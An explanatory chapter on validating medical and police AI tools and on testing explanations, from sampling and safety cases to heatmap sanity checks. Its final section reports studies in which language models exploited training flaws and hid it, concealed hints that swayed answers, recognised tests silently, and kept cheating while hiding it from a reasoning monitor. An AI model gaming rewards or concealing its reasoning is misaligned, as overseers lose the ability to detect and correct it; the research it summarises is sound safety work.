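Risk-based selection puts the most test cases where errors are likely or do the most harm. Suppose 1% of the department's patients have weak immune systems, and doctors judge a missed pneumonia ten times as harmful for them as for other patients. The testers might then give this group as many test cases as an ordinary group that made up 10% of patients. These weights are guesses, and they cover only conditions that someone has thought of. A list of conditions drawn up at Mount Sinai might well have left out the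 inverted colours of the emergency department's X-rays. The hospital therefore needs a plain random sample too.

Groups that are rare in the training data need special attention, even if they are common elsewhere. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, makes this point in *Validation and verification* (2025). Its example is an algorithm trained on domestic abuse data, which might not work accurately on female perpetrators or male victims.

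### Testing on local and external data

The contract requires the tool to flag at least 90% of pneumonia cases. To estimate a rate of about 90% to within 5 points either way, the hospital needs

*n* = 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 138

cases of pneumonia. (If the tool flagged exactly 90% of them, its true rate could still be 85%, so a hospital that wants to confirm the contract's figure needs more cases or a tool that beats it comfortably.) If 2% of the department's X-rays show pneumonia, a random sample has to contain about 6,900 images to include 138 cases. Three radiologists who spend a minute on each image would take 345 hours to label them.

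The testers could reduce the labelling by using the reports that radiologists wrote at the time to choose images. They could draw 138 images whose reports mention pneumonia and 384 whose reports don't, enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 20% to within 4 percentage points. The panel would need about 26 hours to label these. But if the original radiologists missed a quarter of all pneumonia cases, the 384 images would include only about two of the missed ones, so the hospital would learn almost nothing about how the tool does on the cases that its radiologists find hardest.

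The hospital mostly cares about its own patients, but external data shows how well the tool works with machines and patients that the hospital may have next year. A developer who wants to sell to many hospitals needs external validation even more, and the number of hospitals then matters as well as the number of images. Suppose the tool detects 93%, 91%, 92%, 90% and 74% of pneumonia cases at five hospitals, an average of 88%. If detection rates vary between hospitals according to a bell curve, the 95% prediction range for a sixth hospital runs from about 64% to 100%. Ten thousand more images from the same five hospitals would barely narrow that range.

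The testers should fix both the threshold and the pass mark in advance. If the developer adjusts the tool after a disappointing result, the testers should use a new external dataset.

### Testing people and the tool together

A good model can make its users worse. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 85% of pneumonia cases. With the tool, the radiologist's detection rate is

*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*

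where *p* is the share of cases that the tool flags, *a* is the radiologist's detection rate on those cases, and *b* is the rate on the cases that the tool misses. With *p* = 90%, *a* = 95% and *b* = 60%, the result is 91.5%, better than either achieves alone. But a radiologist who comes to trust the tool may hardly look at unflagged images. If *a* is 92% and *b* falls to 10%, the result is 83.8%, worse than having no tool at all.

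*From Bench to Bedside* (2025) describes a prospective study, which follows cases as they arrive, of an AI system that drafts chest X-ray reports. For each patient, one junior radiologist wrote a report starting from the system's draft, and another wrote one without it. Experts then compared reports in pairs. At least three experts preferred the system's own report to a radiologist's in 30% of comparisons. At least three preferred the assisted radiologist's report to the unassisted one's in 52.7% of comparisons between the two.

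A buyer who looked only at the first figure might have rejected a system whose drafts were useful to junior staff. But the second figure is barely more than half, and the assisted and unassisted reports came from different people, so differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap. An expert's preference for a report also doesn't prove the diagnosis is right.

A crossover trial controls for differences between people by having everyone work under both conditions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes one in which eight pathologists judged 658 cases with and without AI help. The researchers randomised which condition came first and left four weeks between the two rounds so the pathologists could forget the cases. This produced 5,264 matched comparisons, but they are far from independent because they all come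 from the same eight people. A trial like this can therefore estimate the average effect on those eight much better than the effect on another pathologist.

Comparing a system's output with people's work is also useful when a task has no single right answer. For a tool that turns interview transcripts into witness statements, the College of Policing suggests giving the same transcripts to the tool and to someone who does this work routinely, then showing an expert both versions in random order. Forces should use transcripts that differ in subject and difficulty, and run the tool several times on each to see how much its output varies.

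### Silent runs and trials

In a silent run, the tool processes live X-rays but nobody treating the patients sees its flags. This can reveal faults that a test on archived images would miss, such as side views reaching the model or flags arriving after the radiologist has finished. It also measures accuracy more cleanly, because the flags can't prompt extra tests or antibiotics and so can't influence the diagnoses that the testers later use as reference answers. Such influence affected the study of the second sepsis model. The hospital needs someone to check flagged images after the radiologist has reported on them, or a patient whose pneumonia the tool had found could go untreated.

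The College of Policing recommends a similar stage, which it calls beta testing, with a few users and live data but no effect on the public. It also tells forces to lock the tool first, so it can't change during testing.

A silent run can't show whether patients get treated sooner. That takes a trial in which the flags reorder the queue. Randomising individual patients doesn't work well in such a trial, because moving some forward delays the others. If 20 X-rays are waiting and each takes three minutes to read, the average patient waits 31.5 minutes for a finished reading when they are read in order of arrival. If the tool moves four to the front, those four patients wait 7.5 minutes on average and the other 16 wait 37.5, so the overall average is still 31.5. Comparing patients in the same queue would make the delay to one group look like a benefit to the other.

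The hospital could instead switch the tool on and off in randomly chosen weeks and compare the time from X-ray to antibiotics. It should also record how long patients with other urgent conditions wait, since a person with a collapsed lung may be among the 16 who moved back. A few months of this would probably be enough to detect a large change in waiting times, but far too short to detect a change in deaths.

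### Monitoring after release

The simplest thing to monitor is how often the tool flags an X-ray. If it performs exactly as the contract requires and 2% of X-rays show pneumonia, it flags about 214 of every 1,000. In a week with 1,000 X-rays, chance typically moves that share by about 1.3 percentage points, so a jump from 21% to 30% would be obvious. But a serious fall in detection would be hard to notice, because a tool that caught 60% of pneumonia cases instead of 90% would flag 208 X-rays instead of 214.

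The hospital needs diagnoses to notice when the tool misses more pneumonia cases than expected. The radiologists read every image anyway, so their reports can show that the tool flagged only 12 of the week's 20 cases instead of the expected 18. Using these reports takes little extra work, but the radiologists have seen the flags and may have missed the same cases as the tool. A panel that hasn't seen the flags could check for this by reading a small random sample of the images.

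Users can change how they respond to a model even when the model stays the same. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system gradually introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half and others accepted nearly all.

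The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Rejection rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. Patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring, but the hospitals didn't introduce the tool at random, and the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled over the same period. Either way, a trial from the first year could be a poor guide to the second.

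### Which changes call for new tests

How much to retest depends on what has changed. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, it should repeat the local test on images from that machine. If it lowers the threshold, it can recalculate detections and false alarms from stored scores without running the model again, but it must recheck the queue, because each flag brings less benefit when more images are flagged. A retrained model needs all the accuracy and robustness tests again, since it may rely on different features. If the hospital decides that radiologists no longer need to read unflagged images, it has a new intended use and must restart validation from the beginning.

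Changes outside the tool matter too. If the hospital hires enough radiologists to clear the queue within minutes, last year's trial no longer applies.

Requiring a full retest after each small update would discourage useful updates. US law therefore lets manufacturers of medical devices get approval in advance for planned changes. In its guidance, the FDA asks them to describe the changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their effects. A manufacturer whose approved plan covers retraining on new X-rays can then release the retrained model without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

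Customers of language models often have less control, because a supplier can change the model behind an online service. Customers can ask for a fixed version and for notice before any change. Kalkar and colleagues hold that an evaluation needs review when an updated version comes into use or the software around the model changes significantly.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026 offers a general method for planning work like this. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation builds its own assessment from Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and these relate to the concepts it wants to measure. The draft includes an example assessment and practical advice on running it.

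The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names. The hospital might use them like this:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The hospital states its objective, which is to treat pneumonia sooner without delaying other urgent patients.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides to measure the time to antibiotics and the wait for unflagged images, and designs a silent run and a trial to do so.
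3. **Apply and measure.** It carries them out.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** Doctors and managers work out what the results support, including what the trial was too small to detect.

The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. According to Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, it warns about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. In the X-ray department, managers might set a target for how long flagged patients wait on average. Staff could meet it by raising the threshold so that the tool flags fewer people, but some patients with pneumonia would then wait longer.

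Marks sees the framework's flexibility as part of its value, and expects auditors and executives to push for standardisation. Their case is reasonable, because if every hospital designs its own assessment, patients and regulators learn very little about how good a tool is from hearing that a hospital completed a TEVV-Athlon.

### Rules for police forces and device makers

The College of Policing says police forces should test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already undergone. This is professional guidance, not law. For tools that predict or classify, the College says forces should report precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the tool catches) instead of accuracy, and weigh false flags and missed cases by their consequences. Missing a threat to someone's life, for example, could do far more harm than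 sending an unnecessary burglary leaflet.

The College uses "verification" and "validation" differently from NIST. It counts a test on data kept out of training as verification, and legal checks, bias audits and attempts to break into the system as validation.

US rules for medical devices place the main duty of validation on the manufacturer. Since February 2026 they have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to validate a design on representative products to ensure it can meet the requirements of its intended use. The manufacturer of the X-ray tool must do this once, and again when a design change calls for it. These rules don't require each hospital to repeat the work on its own patients.

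The police rule protects better against distribution shift, because a force that follows it will have some evidence from its own area. But it only works if each force has analysts, labelled data and time. The medical rule gives the work to the manufacturer, which has the expertise and money, but leaves the hospital to find out whether its patients resemble those in the manufacturer's data. The two rules would work well together, with the manufacturer showing that the product can work and the buyer checking that it works locally.

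### Joining claims to evidence

By this stage, the hospital has test results, trial data and rules for monitoring, but it still has to connect them to the decision to use the tool. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Nuclear and offshore oil companies in Britain have long had to produce safety cases, and the National Health Service in England has long required them for health software, from both the manufacturers and the hospitals that install it.

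The author starts with one main claim, such as "Using the tool to order the queue does not make patients in this department less safe," and then lists the ways it could be false. For example, a patient whom the tool misses could wait too long, or a radiologist could read unflagged X-rays carelessly. For each hazard, the author makes a smaller claim that someone can check. For the first hazard, the claim might be that a radiologist reads every X-ray within an hour. The evidence would be the department's records of waiting times and the code that prevents the tool from removing X-rays from the queue. Neither is enough by itself. For example, the code can't prevent an X-ray from staying in the queue all night if nobody is there to read it.

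Besides safety, the hospital needs to argue that the tool is useful. The main claims for both might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The tool detects at least 90% of pneumonia cases here | Random sample of local images, labelled by a panel | Too few images of rare groups |
| It copes with other machines and patients | Images from several other hospitals | The next machine may differ from all of them |
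| Live images and flags arrive correctly | Silent run | Staff haven't yet reacted to the flags |
| Radiologists read no less accurately with it | Crossover study | A busy night shift may differ from a study |
| Patients with pneumonia get antibiotics sooner | Trial in alternating weeks | The benefit may fade |
| Someone will notice if it gets worse | Weekly flag counts and a regular panel sample | Slow changes may go unnoticed for months |

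Favourable test reports usually lack the information in the third column. This information also makes retesting easier to plan, because staff can look up which claims depend on the part of the system that has changed.

A safety case can still be a bad argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who had prepared its safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and missed serious dangers. People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so it helps to have someone else try to refute the case, preferably someone who won't suffer if the project is cancelled.

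### Local tests and shared datasets

Local validation takes a lot of time, and hospitals repeat much of the same work. If 100 hospitals each spent 345 hours labelling images for the same tool, they would use 34,500 hours of radiologists' time. Small hospitals may not have enough pneumonia cases to validate the tool at all.

Local tests are also poor at telling good tools apart. Suppose one tool detects 90% of pneumonia cases and another detects 93%. If a hospital tests each on 138 pneumonia cases and their mistakes are independent, the measured difference has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the worse tool could easily score higher. On a shared dataset with 5,000 pneumonia cases, the standard error would be about 0.6 points. A shared dataset also lets buyers compare tools that no single hospital could afford to try.

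Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that NIST, in its draft advice, considers automated benchmarks most useful for structured, stable tasks with checkable answers, and less useful when the task keeps changing or people take part in it. By that standard, a benchmark is better suited to testing whether a system detects pneumonia in a fixed set of images than whether it gets patients treated sooner in a busy department.

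A sensible buyer would therefore use shared data to make a shortlist and local data to decide whether to use the best tool on it. The local test can then be fairly small, because it only has to reveal a large problem. If the tool catches 50% of pneumonia cases instead of 90%, a test with even 30 cases will almost certainly show it.

Organisations can share some of the remaining cost. In the second track of a programme that NIST launched in July 2026, organisations submit their own datasets and tasks and find out how leading models perform on them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. This combines relevant data with a common scoring method, but the first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the programme tests models rather than whole systems. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that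 NIST and the agency that buys technology for the US government also plan hands-on testing "within real federal workflows", along with guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt.

### What independent evaluators can establish

A hospital that can't test a tool itself might rely on an outside evaluator. US lawmakers have taken up the idea of an independent verification organisation, a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets stated criteria. Kalkar and colleagues argue that such an organisation's findings should apply only to the version, setting and uses it examined. A favourable finding about the X-ray tool in one hospital would not automatically carry over to another hospital or a different group of patients, and it would not cover the manufacturer's other products.

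Independent testing removes one important reason to doubt a result, which is that the seller chose and marked the test, but other reasons remain. An independent test on 138 cases has the same margin of error as a manufacturer's test of the same size, and neither will reveal a shortcut that exists in every hospital. Evaluators also should not decide how much risk is acceptable. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need an independent check, and evaluators only to apply them.

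Evaluations also depend on how much access evaluators get. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of AI developers who limited access to their models or allowed very little time. Outside evaluation of leading models mostly happens when the developer invites or pays for it, so the developer largely controls what evaluators test and what they may publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees, and disputes over publication have already followed. Companies that use AI products know their own setting, but they rarely get the information they would need from the developer to evaluate a product thoroughly there.

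Kalkar and colleagues all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in more work for independent evaluators. Still, they don't recommend independent evaluation for every use. A company may need no outside check on a model that drafts emails, but may well need one if it uses the same model to screen job applicants.

The laws so far focus on the largest developers. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits, but only of how large developers of the most advanced models handle catastrophic risks. California's law of September 2026 lets the state designate qualified evaluators but doesn't require anyone to hire them. A hospital in either state that wants an independent check of its X-ray tool will probably have to ask for one in the contract.

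## Explanations as evidence of why a model gives its answers

An independent evaluator can test the X-ray tool for months without learning whether it relies on the lungs or on a marker beside them. This matters because a tool that relies on the marker could fail as soon as technicians change how they use the marker. Some developers therefore supply an explanation with each answer, such as a copy of the X-ray with the areas most important to the answer shown in red. Such explanations have exposed shortcuts behind good test scores, but they have also misled people, so they need testing too.

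### Explainability, interpretability and faithfulness

Explainability means giving reasons for a system's outputs, often with a separate method that developers apply after training (a post hoc method). Interpretability is how well people can understand, from a model's design or internals, how it computes its outputs. A scoring sheet that adds two points for a fever and three for a cough is interpretable because a nurse can work through it by hand. The X-ray tool isn't interpretable, but its developer can still offer explanations by colouring parts of the image.

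In a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC (2025) uses the word as an umbrella term and notes that some people call the same thing interpretability. It also separates reasons into rationales, which identify what affected the system's decision, and justifications, which identify something that would be enough to support the decision, whether or not it played any part.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what affected the model's output. An unfaithful explanation can still be persuasive. Suppose a model flags every X-ray that has a bedside marker, and separate software prints "shadow in the lower right lung" next to one of the flags. The radiologist looks, finds the shadow and agrees. The shadow is a good justification for the flag, but it isn't why the model flagged the X-ray, because the model would have flagged a clear lung with the same marker. After a few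 weeks, she may well trust the tool more because of explanations that don't describe how it produces its flags.

### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. For an image, the inputs are pixels, and software displays the scores as a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

Take a toy X-ray model with only two inputs. The strength of a shadow in the lungs, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, and *m* is 1 if the image has a bedside marker and 0 if it doesn't. The model's score is

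*f*(*s*, *m*) = *s* + 3*m* + 2*sm*

An image with *s* = 0.5 and *m* = 1 scores 0.5 + 3 + 1 = 4.5. The last term depends on both inputs, so we need a rule for dividing it between them. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, works like this:

1. Choose a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any features. Here it is *s* = 0 and *m* = 0, which scores 0.
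2. Move from the baseline to the image in a straight line. A fraction α of the way along, *s* is 0.5α and *m* is α.
3. At each point, calculate how fast the score rises with each input (the gradient). For the shadow this is 1 + 2*m*, or 1 + 2α. For the marker it is 3 + 2*s*, or 3 + α.
4. Average the gradients along the line, which gives 2 for the shadow and 3.5 for the marker.
5. Multiply each average by the distance that input moved. The shadow gets 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the marker gets 1 × 3.5 = 3.5.

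The two attributions add up to 4.5, the difference in score between the image and the baseline. The marker accounts for more than three-quarters of that difference. For a real image of 224 by 224 pixels, the software calculates attributions for 50,176 inputs at once and approximates the average with a limited number of steps.

A simpler method uses only the gradient at the image itself, which is 3 for the shadow and 4 for the marker, so the two look about equally important. But the gradient measures the effect of a small further change in each input, not how much the input has contributed.

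The choice of baseline also affects the attribution. A baseline with a marker but no shadow scores 3, so the shadow gets all of the remaining 1.5 points and the marker gets none. This is correct as a comparison with a healthy bedside patient, but a developer who didn't know about the marker could choose such a baseline by accident and never find the problem. Expected gradients, a later version of the method, averages over many real images as baselines. If half of them have a marker, the shadow gets 1.25 points and the marker gets 1.75.

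### From a heatmap to an experiment

Some researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing them.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep network with an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard dataset of 9,963 photographs. Both were good at recognising horses. The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the parts of the previous layer, then repeats this back to the pixels. The network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's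 was brightest on a line of text in the bottom left corner that named the photograph's source.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. To check that the older classifier relied on the tag, the researchers cut it out of horse photographs. Its "horse" score fell significantly, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

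Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software that groups similar ones. It found four different strategies behind the older classifier's "horse" answers, including tags in upright photographs, tags in wide ones, and the wooden hurdles in riding competitions. A single heatmap would have shown only one of these. The software also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they read the heatmaps by hand. The deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that the developers had added to make the images square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on it.

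The medical example is closer to the hospital's problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built COVID-19 detectors the way several published studies had. The 408 positive images came from scientific articles and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from one US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

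A fall like that indicates a problem but doesn't identify its cause. The heatmaps, made with expected gradients, sometimes highlighted the lungs. But they also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that technicians use to mark a patient's left or right side.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the first image and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. Because pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a model, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. None of these lowered the first image's odds as much, and only four raised the second image's odds as much. The figures come from a single pair of images, so they show how strongly the letters can affect an answer but not how often they decide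 one.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data instead of in a finished model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each test for one kind of difference between images with and without COVID-19. In COVIDx, a popular public dataset, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis. The same check found no such shortcuts in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. A developer can run this check before training a model, but it doesn't establish that any particular model uses sharpness.

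### Heatmaps that ignore the model

In both studies, the researchers formed a suspicion from the heatmap and confirmed it by changing an image. Without the second step, it's hard to know whether a heatmap describes the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made new heatmaps as they went.

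Heatmaps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which measures the influence of regions in a network's last convolutional layer. But heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards, barely changed even when the network was useless. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without a trained model.

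In another check, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits. If a heatmap stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the model connects images with diagnoses.

A bird was still visible in the integrated gradients heatmap after the researchers had randomised many of the network's layers, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones. The bird remained visible because step 5 of the method multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels therefore tend to stand out whatever the network has learned.

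Failing these checks may not be strong evidence against a saliency method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a heatmap can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong parts of the image.

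### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A hospital needs explanations most when it doesn't know what faults to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation by deliberately building faulty models. In one experiment, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. Other models relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background, and the researchers repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

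The researchers identified the faulty models by adding the signal to ordinary images. They counted a model as faulty if this switched its answer to the class associated with the signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

The heatmaps separated the two kinds of model much less clearly. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. On their similarity scale, identical images score 1 and two random images score near 0. Across four methods and three datasets, the average similarity was 0.47 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag, and 0.41 to 0.81 for models that ignored it. So heatmaps often highlighted the tag when it made no difference to the answer. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, which is much less visible than a tag or stripes.

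The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts and others didn't. These are the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
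|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but the only group that clearly rejected it had been both warned and shown the importance of named concepts. That method measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user supplies, such as "tag", so someone has to think of the tag first.

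These results seem to conflict with the horse photographs, where heatmaps revealed a tag that nobody had suspected. Part of the explanation is that the researchers looked at different kinds of images. When Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown shortcut, they examined only images without the tag, and a heatmap can't highlight something that isn't there. Lapuschkin and colleagues went through a dataset in which a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag. The X-ray tool's developer would also have a better chance of finding the shortcut, because the marker appears on 95% of the archive's pneumonia images. A shortcut that affected one image in 500 would be harder to find. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, also argues that some post hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

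Newer work mostly tries to rely less on visual inspection. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that models can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray using cues that people can't see, so inspecting heatmaps may not help. It proposes using correlations between heatmaps to find suspicious regions automatically. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace an answer to specific regions of individual training images and report finding shortcuts that ordinary attribution missed.

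Even when a heatmap is good, the usual methods don't identify which component inside the model is responsible for a shortcut, and they can't establish causation. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) stresses this limit in its discussion of chest X-ray models.

### When a language model explains itself

A language model can write its own explanation. The long working of a reasoning model, often called a chain of thought, may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test it the same way they test a heatmap. They add something to the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

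In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations gave plausible arguments for A and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the same idea on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit a flaw in their training tasks. They did so in more than 99% of cases, but in five of six set-ups they mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

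The omission rate for language models varies with the model, the kind of hint and the difficulty of the question. But the basic finding has recurred. In a 2026 study, for example, Heidari and colleagues found that models showed internal signs of recognising a test but rarely mentioned it.

Written reasoning can still help a person or another model monitor for misbehaviour. The monitor doesn't need a complete account of how the model reached its answer, only enough to raise suspicion. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor caught 95% of certain cheats on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it could read only the model's actions. They also tried training the model not to write about cheating. With too much of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it.

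In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a team at Google DeepMind both found that when a task was so hard that a model needed to write out its working, the working usually revealed what the model was doing. By contrast, a simple hint, such as a professor's opinion, can change a model's answer without any working. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested monitoring more widely in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) and found that reading a model's reasoning generally worked better than reading its actions alone, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

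A suspicious sentence in a model's reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, especially on easy tasks. Most of these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Changes in how developers train reasoning models could make the text more or less informative, so monitoring needs to be retested on each new model.

### Whether validation can replace explanation

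If explanations are this unreliable, regulators might do better to check only whether a system works. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue for making validation central to AI regulation. They point out that researchers don't agree on what interpretability means, that many explanation methods mislead, and that an explanation can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation. Validation is based on results, so regulators can apply it to systems that nobody can explain. It may also cost less. They want testing before and after release, independent audits, common standards and legal liability for failures.

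They think developers should still invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit to fairness or oversight is large, and that validation "must not become a justification for perpetuating opacity". Their main claim is that a reliable but opaque system, such as an accurate diagnostic tool, can deserve trust without an explanation.

How well this works for the X-ray tool depends on what counts as validation. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel define it as ensuring that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. The marker rule would probably pass at the first hospital, where it is right on 95% of images every month, gives the same answer when someone repeats an image, and isn't affected by changes in brightness. A trial of the intended use would be a better test, because it would show that patients with pneumonia weren't getting antibiotics any sooner. It wouldn't show why,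 which the developer would need to know before repairing the tool.

DeGrave and colleagues found that their COVID-19 models could identify the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and a cue like that can inflate the score in an external test. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease, and that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. The second conclusion goes further than their evidence, given how many explanation methods fail simple checks.

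Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that post hoc explanations can't be completely faithful to the model they explain. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would amount to the same model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. She recommends using models that people can understand directly instead.

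Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and test results. In her best-known example, a few rules about age and past offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as accurately as a commercial program that may use more than 130 factors. She also argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect, there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

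Her case is weaker for images. Lorch, Scheler and Riess (2022), in *Compliance Challenges in Forensic Image Analysis Under the Artificial Intelligence Act*, discuss programs that detect faked photographs and videos. Interpretable detectors work well when the traces of faking are strong, but deep learning does better when the traces are weak, for example in compressed images.

Suppose the hospital's developer builds an interpretable tool that measures the shadow in six zones of the lungs and adds up points. Anyone can see that the marker isn't one of the inputs, but another neural network will probably measure the shadows from the pixels. Zech and colleagues found that many separate regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify its hospital, so the measurements could still contain information about where the image came from.

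The interpretable tool may also miss more cases. If the hospital sees 1,000 pneumonia cases a year, a detection rate 2 percentage points lower would leave 20 more patients unflagged. Before deciding whether to accept this, the developer should compare both tools at other hospitals. If the opaque tool's 2-point lead appears only on images from the first hospital, the marker may be the reason for it.

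### Explanations as claims to test

A third position is that an explanation is a hypothesis. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) call a heatmap a measurement and reserve the word "explanation" for a plain-language description that predicts what the model will do. For example, "The model flags X-rays that contain a bedside marker" is an explanation, and anyone can try to refute it.

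Researchers tested explanations of a model that estimates the risk from bowel cancer using microscope images of tissue. Earlier analyses suggested that healthy-looking glands and immune cells lower the model's score, and that tumour cells mixed with fat raise it. The researchers moved a small window across the tissue, so that each feature gradually came into view, and recorded the score. Tumour cells mixed with fat consistently raised the score, as expected. In the reported examples, however, glands and immune cells also raised it, contrary to the explanation.

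Schirris and colleagues tested how well explanations of a cancer model's scores help predict those scores. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, a description of each of 132 small images and an explanation, and asked it to guess whether the cancer model's score was high or low. With the detailed explanation, the AUROC was 0.62. With an absurd explanation about cows and camels, it was 0.55, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A much shorter explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, did as well as the detailed one. This is a small study of one model, and GPT-4o may have misread some of the tissue, but it shows that people can compare explanations by how well they predict a model's scores, as well as by how convincing they sound.

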